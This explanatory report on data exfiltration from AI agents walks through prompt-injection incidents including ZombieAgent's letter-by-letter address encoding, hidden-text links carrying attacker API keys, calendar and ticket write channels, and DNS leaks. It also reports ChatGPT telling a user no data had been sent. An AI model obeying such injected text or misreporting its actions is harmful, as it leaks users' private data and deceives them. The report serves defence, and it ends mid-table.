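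The other measures that worked did not require any model to spot the attack. An allowlist of permitted destinations blocked every leak by design. Splitting the work between two copies of the model did the same. One copy chose the action without seeing the page, and the other read the page without having the token. A filter that searched outgoing data for the token was less dependable. The researchers set it up to undo several encodings, but it missed every leak in ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places.

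All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to an agent bought today. Even against these models, thirteen newly invented cover stories failed in all 130 trials, and calling the token a credential seemed to make gpt-4o more resistant. The attack also failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, although the model leaked through OpenAI's programming interface. Rahman and Kim could not tell what protected the product, and 48 trials cannot rule out a true leak rate as high as 7.4%. Their firmer result is that a score of zero on familiar attacks gave almost no indication of how gpt-4o would respond to the same request in different words.

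### How small rates add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, this is about 63% for 100 attempts. At the 0.21% that OpenAI reports for Astra, the probability would be about 19% for 100 attempts and about 88% for 1,000.

Real attempts are seldom independent. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% after eight. Presumably the attack succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, however often the attacker tried.

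This makes the simple formula too pessimistic for one well-protected target, but it is less reassuring across many targets. Suppose a certain email always steals data from one of a hundred mailboxes and never from the other 99. Sending it a hundred times to one of the 99 steals nothing, but sending it once to all hundred results in one theft.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of the integrity-signature page, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. At that average, the formula gives an 89% chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. An attacker who tried three different versions would have succeeded about 96% of the time, because changing the wording avoids repeating a failure. These numbers are rough, since there were only five versions and ten trials of each, but they show clearly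 enough that varying the attack helps.

Attackers can also test their injections in private, where the target doesn't see the failures. GPT-Red tried its attacks in a simulation before targeting an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then met all three of its goals on the live system, including cutting the price of an item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Similarly, an applicant could test injections on a personal subscription to the assistant the HR officer uses, then send her only the version that worked. Her employer would see one email, so limits on repeated attempts would not help.

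### Attacks found in the wild

Laboratory rates do not measure how often anyone attempts prompt injection, or how often it works outside a test. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures are success rates in evaluation environments, not the probability of a breach.

There is good evidence that people attempt prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten sets of hidden instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on web pages. Some were fairly harmless, such as one that told an AI to credit a named consultant and recommend hiring him. Another told coding agents to delete files. A third gave full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, which Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani took to be ready for real use rather than a test. The closest to data theft asked the agent to "send me the secret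 API key", a password that one program uses to access another.

Forcepoint found these instructions, but the article identifies no agent that obeyed them and no victim, so none is a proven theft. Many used stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which the better current models resist easily. Such phrases are also the easiest to search for, so a survey of web pages will tend to find crude attacks and miss an injection that reads like a routine work email.

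The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because victims can't count on noticing one. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both gave the customer little or no visible sign of an attack, so a successful attack of either kind might never be reported publicly.

### How much risk remains

The optimistic case is stronger than it was a year ago. The success rates of Gray Swan's attacks more than halved between successive models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also add classifiers and confirmation steps around the model, and the ChatGPT result suggests that a product can be much harder to attack than the model inside it. Companies already operate despite phishing, which they have never eliminated. If an attack needs months of skilled work and fails against most targets, many attackers will look for something easier.

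The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that falling attack success rates will lead to a complete fix. David C's comparison with SQL injection implies that developers can make models less likely to confuse data with instructions but cannot rule it out. He advised developers to design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and to limit the damage. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Attackers are also improving their methods. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

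The 2026 results fit the agency's view better than a claim that the problem is solved, though people can still disagree about how much the remaining risk matters. A 2% chance within fifteen attempts may be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but it is harder to accept for one that can open every sick note in a company, especially since the attacker chooses how many companies to try.

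Even perfect resistance to injection would leave some leaks, because a model can still misread its own user's instructions and, for example, attach the wrong file to a message the user asked it to send. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces where the difficulty came from ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The model sent data somewhere it should not have in 4.3% of these tests. When a policy required it to ask the user before certain actions, the rate was about the same, at 4.5%, although the same policy had reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce far fewer.

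## The channels through which an agent can send data out

After an injection succeeds, the attacker still needs a way to receive the data. An exfiltration channel is any effect of an agent's behaviour that can carry data and that an attacker can observe. A browsing tool is an obvious example, but a calendar entry works just as well if the attacker can read the calendar. An administrator who checks only tools that resemble network tools will therefore miss some channels.

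Researchers make a similar mistake when they judge leaks by what the agent tells its user. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of leaks through tool calls, counted them from observed network traffic instead. That method would still miss some of the cases below, where the data never left the provider's own servers.

### Data in a web address

EchoLeak put stolen data in the address of an image, and ShadowLeak put it in the address of a page that the agent opened. A link preview, which a chat program makes by fetching the linked page, can send data out the same way.

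A channel of this kind can also work in both directions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026. The victim clicked a genuine Copilot link containing the attacker's prompt. Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot then kept returning to the attacker's server for more instructions, even after the victim had closed the chat. The attacker could base each new question on the last answer, for example by learning the victim's industry and then asking about something more sensitive. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

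An agent can leak data by looking up a web address, even if it never connects to the site. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which converts names into numeric addresses. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server that receives these queries and read any name looked up under the domain, including a made-up name that contains stolen data.

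Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an attack that used DNS lookups to send data out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the environment but still allowed these lookups. The researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT to act as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received an ordinary-looking answer. Meanwhile, the attacker's server received the name and the model's medical assessment.

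ChatGPT never asked for approval, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, it said no. Check Point Research explains that the model treated the environment as having no way to send data out, so it did not classify the lookups as a transfer. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. In September, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a set of flaws in Salesforce's agents, named SalesBleed, had exposed customer records through DNS. DNS tunnelling is much older than AI agents, but apparently each vendor still has to block it separately.

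### Writing where the attacker can read

In January 2026, the security company Miggo described an attack on Google's Gemini that used only the victim's calendar. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised a day of the victim's meetings, including private ones, in the description of a new event, and gave the victim a harmless reply. The Hacker News reports that many companies' calendar settings made the new event visible to the attacker.

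SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and fixed the flaw. A list of permitted websites would not have prevented the theft, because Gemini did not need to contact any website. Whether the new event leaked anything depended on who could see the calendar.

The instructions were also hard to recognise as an attack, because people do ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. Miggo called the text plausible as a user's request, and harmful only because of what Gemini's permissions let it do. One response is to restrict how an agent combines these actions. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists "tool chaining policies" among Google's defences. Such a policy could require an agent that has just read private meetings to ask before it writes anything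 other people can see.

Calendars are only one example. The security company Praetorian, quoted in The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become a channel. Praetorian had got a model to reveal its hidden instructions by having it write them into form fields. For the HR officer's assistant, the channel could be a shared folder of interview documents, or a status note that applicants can see when they log in to the recruitment site.

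### An approved service where the attacker has an account

Anthropic's Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can connect to only a few approved services. One of these was Anthropic's own programming interface (API), and anyone can open an API account. Luz (2026) shows in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* how an attacker could use such an account to collect a stranger's data. Luz's employer, Oasis Security, published the attack in March 2026 under the name Claudy Day.

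The attack began with a link that opened Claude with text already in the input box. Part of that text was invisible, so the user saw an innocent request and pressed Enter. The hidden text contained an API key for the attacker's account. A second flaw, in Anthropic's website, would have let an attacker distribute the link through a Google ad that displayed Claude's real domain.

Luz first considered having Claude send the stolen text to the API as a prompt, using the attacker's key. The data would have reached an account the attacker owned, but Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their keys, so the attacker could not have read it.

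Claude could send data out through the API's file storage, which accepted files of up to 500 MB. The attacker could then list the uploaded files and, from their own account, ask Claude to read them out. In the demonstration, Claude searched the user's past conversations for a prompt about health, saved it to a file and uploaded it. The hidden text described this as a programming exercise with a dummy key, in which the upload was supposed to fail.

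Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before publication. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary last updated on 27 May, still describes the file-storage route and the website flaw as "being addressed".

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the file-storage route in October 2025. Anthropic closed that report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) notes that PromptArmor used the same route in January 2026 against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work.

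Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains what went wrong in Cowork. The company had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers it a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function available there. Cowork now passes each API request through a checkpoint that rejects any key except the one issued for that session. The checkpoint has to run on the user's computer, because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

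The same problem arises with any service that both a company and its attackers can join. If the HR officer's employer lets her assistant upload documents to a file-sharing site, the assistant may also be able to upload them to the applicant's folder on that site.

### A choice among fixed addresses

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attack of the same name got round OpenAI's ban on altered addresses, introduced after ShadowLeak. The attacker's email supplied 37 complete addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The email told ChatGPT to find private information, convert it to lower case and open the matching address for each character. To send the word "asthma", ChatGPT would open the addresses for a, s, t, h, m and a.

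The attacker's server recorded the order in which ChatGPT opened these addresses, and that order encoded the private data. No address contained private data itself, and ChatGPT opened each one exactly as written. To preserve the order, Radware added numbered versions of each address, so that one meant "a" in the first position and another meant "a" in the second. A ten-character block of letters and digits then needed 360 addresses, which a program can generate instantly.

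Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless the links appeared in a well-known public index. An attacker's 37 new addresses would presumably not be in one.

### Other agents with wider powers

An agent with no useful channel of its own may be able to call another agent that has one. The security company AppOmni demonstrated this in ServiceNow, which many companies use to manage IT requests and other internal records. ServiceNow's agents can find each other and share work if they belong to the same team.

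In AppOmni's test, the attacker was a user who could create tickets but not read other users' tickets. The attacker wrote a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the description of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. It also told the agent to look for another agent if it could not do this itself. An administrator then asked an agent that reads and categorises tickets to process the attacker's ticket. That agent recruited a record-management agent, which could also edit tickets. Both worked with the administrator's permissions, so the restricted text ended up in the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

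As in the Gemini attack, the data left when an agent wrote it somewhere the attacker could read. However, someone who checked only the first agent's tools would have concluded that it could not write there. An inventory has to include the tools of every agent the first agent can call on, and ServiceNow's default settings put agents on the same team, often without the customer realising.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, agreed in The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI, but he considered this alarming. ServiceNow has a point, since a customer can put agents on separate teams or require approval before an agent edits a record. But a change to the documentation protects only the customers who read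 it and act on it, while a bug fix protects them all.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data could stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. A program that does its job badly leaves incorrect results as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. An injected agent is in a similar position to the untrustworthy program, with the attacker in the owner's place.

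Lampson divided leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a file, or the calendar event and the ticket in the attacks above. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, since the program could encode data in the amount. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all". For instance, a program might alternate between heavy and light use of the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Later writers often use "covert channel" for hidden signals in storage as well.

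One of the examples closely resembles ZombieAgent. On some systems, nobody can write to a file while another program is reading it. A program with read-only access can therefore signal to its owner by opening and closing a file, whatever the file contains, because the owner can test whether it is in use. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that such channels are typically a side effect of software working properly, and that description also fits ServiceNow's agents.

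Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between runs, because it could otherwise collect data and hand it over later. ChatGPT does have a memory, and Radware used a shared file to store two rules in it. The first was to read the attacker's email and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message, and the second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used connected accounts, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and connected accounts afterward.

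The simplest complete solution is to forbid the program from calling any other program, which Lampson dismissed as impractical. The alternative is "masking", where the customer determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would fix the bill in advance so that its amount could reveal nothing. Masking can be inefficient. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner responded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

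An agent that writes freely has many more ways to hide a signal than the programs of 1973 had. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists invisible characters, extra spaces, the order of items in structured data, the choice between synonyms, and the length and timing of messages. Images and audio can also carry hidden signals. A message with a hidden signal can go to an approved recipient and look ordinary to the person who approves it.

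Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, built a monitor that removes many of these signals. It strips invisible characters, puts structured data into a standard order and can have a second model rephrase the whole message. In tests of fifteen encoding methods, it reduced the measured capacity of every channel to zero except the average brightness of images, where it could only limit the capacity.

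That is a good result, but it covers only the channels someone thought to test. Lampson doubted that there would be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. Rephrasing is also limited because it is supposed to preserve a message's meaning. If the assistant offers the applicant an interview on Tuesday, the rewritten email must still say Tuesday, so the choice of day can still encode private data.

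### How much a channel can carry

A channel's capacity is measured in bits, and one bit can answer a yes-or-no question. A choice among N equally available options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a visit to one of ZombieAgent's 37 addresses carries at most log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. k visits carry up to k times as much.

Sending a 16-digit card number takes 16 visits at one digit per visit. Digits use only ten of the 37 addresses, so an attacker who used all 37 could send the number in 11 visits.

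Halving the list of addresses removes only one bit per visit, so an attacker with 18 addresses instead of 37 would need 13 visits for the card number instead of 11. Even with a single address, an agent can leak one bit by either visiting it or not. Metere notes that an agent can likewise always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

Suppose the HR officer's employer cannot close the channel but limits her assistant to 20 visits a day. The table assumes that the attacker has 37 addresses and encodes the data efficiently, except for the contract, which the assistant sends one character at a time.

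| Information | Bits | Visits | Time at 20 visits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one employee's sick note mentions depression | 1 | 1 | First day |
| One diagnosis from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 2 | First day |
| One of 500 employees, and that person's diagnosis from the list | 19 | 4 | First day |
| A 16-digit card number | 53 | 11 | First day |
| Which of 500 employees have a particular condition | 500 | 96 | 5 days |
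| A contract of 250,000 characters | 1.3 million | 250,000 | 34 years |

The limit protects the contract very well. Compression might cut the 34 years to 17, but few attackers would wait that long. The limit also rules out bulk theft of the kind Claudy Day allowed, where one upload could hold 500 MB. But it barely protects the sick note, and within a working week an attacker could extract a complete list of who has a particular illness.

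Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a cheaper alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage. Metere's monitor uses a version of this, giving each destination a budget of suspicious bits that refills at a fixed rate. Once it runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. The stated aim is to make it infeasible to steal "a key, a credential, or a customer record at a useful rate". This makes sense for a long cryptographic key, because half of the key may be useless to the thief, but a single bit can reveal an entire personal fact. An attacker who can reach several destinations may have several budgets to use, unless the company also sets an overall limit.

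A one-bit theft works only if the attacker knows which question to ask and the model finds the right document, interprets it correctly and follows a conditional instruction. An applicant who has never heard of the employee cannot ask about her by name, but a former partner or a colleague with a grudge could. An attacker with a two-way channel, as in Reprompt, can start with a general question and narrow it down.

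The applicant's hidden text could tell the HR officer's assistant to propose an interview on Tuesday if a named employee's sick note mentions depression, and on Thursday if it does not. The assistant drafts a reply offering Tuesday, and the officer sees nothing wrong and approves it. The applicant then knows that the sick note mentions depression, even though the email doesn't mention the employee.

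Neither blocking outside web pages nor limiting the number of emails would stop this, because the assistant needs to send only one email, and the officer wants it sent. Masking would work if the officer chose the day herself and sent a standard letter, because the assistant would then have nothing to vary. She could also have the reply drafted by an agent that cannot open the sick note. Either measure would protect the employee, but the officer would lose some of the help she wanted from the assistant.

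## Filtering by content: what data-loss prevention can and cannot catch

A scanner cannot detect the leak in an email that offers an interview on Tuesday, even if the choice of day reveals a colleague's illness. In most of the attacks described so far, though, the agent copied the data itself into a message or a web address, either plainly or in a simple code. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software looks for such copies and can catch many of them, provided that it checks each message before it is sent and that nobody has disguised the contents.

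### One email through the pipeline

Suppose the applicant's hidden instruction has worked, and the HR officer's assistant has drafted this reply: "Thank you for applying. Health information on file: Maria Keller, staff number 20417, absent 3 to 28 March, moderate depression." The company's DLP software now inspects the email.

Pattern matching looks for text in a known format. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last is calculated from the others by a formula called a checksum, which rules out nine in ten random numbers of that length. Many identifiers have no checksum. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, which documents the scanner in its Purview software, gives the example of Argentina's eight-digit identity number. The scanner reports one only if a keyword such as "DNI" or "Identidad" appears within 250 characters of it. An administrator could write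 a similar rule for five digits near the words "staff number", which would catch this email but miss the same email without those words.

With exact data matching, the company supplies the values to look for. HR could upload a table of staff numbers and names, and a five-digit order number would then not trigger an alert. Microsoft's upload tool first converts the table into scrambled codes, with random data mixed in, so the company need not hand over a readable staff list. Microsoft recommends searching for a value with a fixed format, such as an ID number, and using names only as supporting evidence, because searching for all full names produces too many matches. The assistant's email would match because it contains both the number and the name, but a message without the number, such as "Maria Keller, depression", would not.

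A document fingerprint recognises a form by its printed wording. The company uploads a blank sick-note form, and the scanner looks for documents that contain enough of the same text. An administrator can set the threshold between 30% and 90%. This would catch the form if the assistant attached it as a text file, but not an email that copies one line from it. According to Microsoft, it also misses password-protected files and files that contain only images, and an employee may well send HR a photograph of a sick note.

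Sensitivity labels are tags, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file or email. Microsoft lets administrators stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from using the content of items with a chosen label. If the HR officer's assistant had a setting like this and someone had labelled the sick note, the assistant could not have quoted it. But the drafted reply is a new email with no label, so a rule that checks only the labels on outgoing mail would let it through.

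A trained classifier estimates from context whether a text contains sensitive information. It could recognise the reply as health information about a named person without relying on the staff number. It outputs a probability, so the company has to choose the threshold for acting on it. A randomness test would not flag the reply, because it looks for strings such as passwords and encryption keys, whose characters do not follow the patterns of ordinary words.

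When the software finds a match, it can block the message, mask the sensitive parts or ask someone what to do. Amazon Web Services' guide *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* explains that blocking replaces the whole response with a standard message, while masking replaces each sensitive item with its type, such as {NAME}. Masking works poorly here because an email that reads "{NAME}, absent 3 to 28 March, moderate depression" would still identify Maria Keller to anyone who knew which staff were away in March.

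Asking means holding the email until a person approves it, an option that OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes for tool calls. Some companies also let staff override a DLP warning by typing a business reason. Only the officer should be able to do that, since an agent that has followed an injected instruction could also write a plausible reason. Microsoft's *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell* suggests blocking high-confidence matches and only sending a notification for weaker ones. High-confidence rules cause the fewest false alarms but also miss the most leaks.

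### What Silent Egress measured

*Silent Egress*, a study by four researchers at eBay, tested several of these checks against the same attack. The agent they built ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small model with about seven billion parameters, and automatically fetched a preview of any link in the conversation. The researchers put a secret key in its context window and asked it to summarise a web page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained an instruction, worded as "verify connectivity" or something similar, to open an address with the key added to it. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction was to send the key either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

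The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer gave no sign of the leak, so a filter that examined only the answer would have missed those attacks.

The researchers then compared defences, with 30 runs for each. They used only the version of the attack that put the instruction in the body of the page and asked for the whole key at once.

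| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the key | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A rule telling the model to ignore instructions from the web | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The rule and the tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| A list of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| A filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| A keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
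| A randomness test | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Checking the model's requests worked much better than asking it to behave, which is plausible. The zero leaks recorded for the two content checks are less convincing. The keyword filter blocked addresses containing words such as "secret", "password" or "api_key", and it acted in only seven of the 30 runs. The paper suggests that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the key in the others. But an encoded key would have passed the filter and reached the attacker's server, which received nothing. Either something else stopped the other 23 attempts or the experiment failed to record them.

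The randomness test has a similar problem. It blocked any value longer than ten characters whose entropy exceeded 4 bits per character. Entropy here is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the string, so a string that uses many characters evenly scores higher than one that repeats a few. The agent apparently did not try to send the key while this test was on. The paper attributes this to the model avoiding random-looking values under such monitoring, but the filter as described only inspects addresses, and nothing in that description would have alerted the model to it.

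The test also might not have caught the key. The paper's example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has an entropy of about 3.85 bits, below the threshold. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits, so the test can never block a value of 16 characters or fewer.

The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing the word "collect", which the paper's sample attack used. An attacker could avoid this block by using a different word.

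Splitting the key made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Going by the results for each combination, the agent contacted the server in 99% of runs when told to send the whole key and in 77% when told to send it in four pieces. The paper gives no figure for how often all four pieces arrived. It reports Leak@k, the share of runs in which some sensitive data appeared in the first k requests. For split transfers, Leak@1 was 26.3% and Leak@3 was 15.8%. Under that definition, Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because a run that leaks data in its first request has also leaked data within its first three.

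The study also never tested its content filters on split transfers, although it concludes that splitting bypasses simple DLP. The conclusion is still plausible, because a piece such as "SECR" contains none of the filter's keywords and is far too short for the randomness test.

The paper acknowledges that the conditions favoured the attacker. The key was already in the context window, and the agent had almost no standing rules. Gray Swan's results show that the leading models now resist most injections, despite the paper's argument that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The 88% figure therefore applies to a small, undefended agent. The 95% figure is likely to hold more widely, because an agent using any model can open an address without mentioning it in its answer.

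### Checks that come too late

A filter that recognises sensitive data perfectly can still fail if it runs at the wrong moment. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search tool for companies. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained the attacker's prompt. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox, took the title of an email and put it in an image's address. In Varonis' example, the title included a login code.

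Microsoft had tried to prevent this by wrapping each finished Copilot answer in a code block, so that a browser would display an image tag as text instead of loading the image. But Copilot shows its answers as it writes them, so the browser requested the image as soon as the tag appeared, and the data left before the software added the code block. The request went to Bing, which Microsoft's content security policy allowed, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address, much as the Teams service had in EchoLeak.

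Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and fixed it on its own servers. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

Varonis' *Reprompt* shows that Copilot's safeguard applied only to the first web request. When the researchers told Copilot to fetch the same address twice, with the phrase "HELLOWORLD1234!" in it, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but left it in the second. Varonis thinks the designers probably limited the safeguard for speed. Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and patched it the following January.

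Every check makes the user wait. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents checks the user's input while the agent runs, so the agent may already have used its tools by the time a check fails. Developers can choose to make the agent wait for the check instead. A product could limit the delay by showing plain text immediately, since only the user sees it, and holding back only links, images and tool calls until they have been checked.

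Some filters don't examine the riskiest output. AWS's personal-data filter, for example, does not evaluate what a model writes into a tool call. The HR assistant sends its email through tool calls, so if a developer relied on this filter alone, it would check what the assistant tells the officer but not what it tells the applicant.

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* advises developers to send every kind of output through the same filter, including messages to other agents, audit logs and notes saved to memory. Together with the two Copilot flaws, this advice implies that the filter must check every outbound action, including each retry, before it takes effect.

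### Codes, paraphrase and inference

Even a filter in the right place has to interpret the text it checks. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) doubt that any filter can do this reliably. They distinguish syntactic filters, which look for a given pattern, from semantic filters, which classify text by its meaning, and they prove a limit on semantic filters that examine only a model's output.

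The proof starts from the principle that if a text is forbidden, any encoded version that the recipient can decode is forbidden too. It also assumes that the model can apply any code the recipient asks for. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. Nothing in the permitted text shows whether the recipient has the key to that code, so a filter that follows the principle would have to forbid the permitted text as well. The only filters that satisfy the principle are therefore one that forbids everything and one that permits everything.

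In practice, filters can do better than the principle suggests, because it treats an innocent sentence as dangerous if anyone could have agreed a secret meaning for it. An attacker who relies on injection has to explain the code to the model first. Glukhov and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a filter that examines the input as well as the output. Such a filter might detect that an applicant's email asks for health information in Base64.

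Simple codes can still get data past a scanner. The scanner can decode common ones before it searches, but only those its designers anticipated, which is how ROT13 got past Rahman and Kim's filter. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot, in which the prompt made Copilot encode data from a connected mailbox in Base64 before sending it. Varonis says this helped the data avoid filters that search outgoing requests for passwords and keys.

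Paraphrase can get private information past a filter without any encoding. "Maria has been very low since the autumn, and her doctor wants her to rest" describes an illness without a clinical term, a staff number or a surname. A keyword list would miss it, though a good classifier probably would not. Information that the reader has to infer is harder to catch. "Ms Keller is free on Tuesdays and Thursdays, but spends the other mornings at the clinic on Mill Street" sounds like scheduling, but a reader who knows that the clinic provides only dialysis can infer that she has kidney failure. To catch this, a filter would need the same information about the clinic as the recipient has.

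An attacker can also spread the information over several messages, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. In their example, a user who wants a program that secretly records what someone types could ask separately for an email inviting people to download a file, a function that records keystrokes and a function that sends a file to a server. Each request has innocent uses. In the HR case, one message might say that employee 20417 is on sick leave until May, and another that Maria Keller's staff number is 20417. A filter that examines messages one at a time would have to recognise each half as sensitive by itself.

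The method is limited because the attacker must know which harmless pieces to request and how to fit them together. But Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, two permitted replies are enough to extract forbidden text. The attacker lets one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1, as with Tuesday and Thursday, then asks for the text one bit at a time.

### What a refusal gives away

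A filter can reveal information by blocking a message. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues studied filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data word for word. If such a filter lets a passage through, the passage was not in the training data, but if the model fails to produce a passage it normally would, that passage probably was.

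The researchers tried this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with such a filter. They took code that had been added to a popular project on different dates and tested which parts Copilot would reproduce. With the filter on, it could reproduce everything added after October 2021, which indicated when Copilot's owners had last collected training data.

In a second experiment, the researchers recovered private encryption keys from a filter on GPT-Neo, an open model. They added 1,000 keys to the filter's list. The model had not been trained on these keys, so any information about them had to come from the filter. The researchers guessed each key piece by piece, repeating every guess many times in the prompt so that the model would be almost certain to continue it. If the expected piece still did not appear, the filter had presumably blocked it, which meant the guess was right. They recovered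 about 90% of the keys this way, using roughly 340,000 queries.

An exact-match DLP table could leak in a similar way. Suppose HR loads names and diagnoses into the table so that the scanner can catch both. An applicant then writes, "Please quote my reference, Keller depression, in your reply." The assistant does not need to open the sick note or follow any hidden instruction. The applicant can tell whether the pair is in the table by checking whether the reference comes back masked.

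Nobody could send an HR department 340,000 emails unnoticed, but one email might be enough to confirm a suspicion about a colleague. Blocking the whole reply would reveal less than masking, because applicants often hear nothing for ordinary reasons. Sending the same standard acknowledgement in either case would reveal even less, provided other applicants received it too.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a related weakness in filters that compare one customer's queries with another's. One such filter, designed to detect attacks, rejected any image that resembled an earlier query. They submitted 2,000 images, 1,000 of which other users had already sent, and used the rejections to identify those 1,000 without error.

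A refusal that gives reasons can reveal even more. In CoSnitch, Varonis asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt until the user pressed Enter. Copilot's explanation included an undocumented setting that had once allowed this and a list of the protections that now disabled it. The researchers added the setting to a link and it worked. Varonis reported this to Microsoft in December 2025, and the patches arrived in August 2026. A safer design records the reason for a refusal in an internal log and shows the user a fixed message, although this makes it harder for an honest user to work out what went wrong.

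### A hundred alerts for each leak

Real leaks are rare, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 messages in a month, and ten of them leak private data. The filter catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On average, it flags 9.5 leaks and about 1,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

If b is the share of messages that are leaks, d is the share of leaks the filter detects, and f is the share of other messages it wrongly flags, then the proportion of alerts that are real is db / (db + f(1 − b)). When b is very small, f matters far more than d.

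| Filter | Alerts | Real leaks among them | Share of alerts that are real | Leaks missed |
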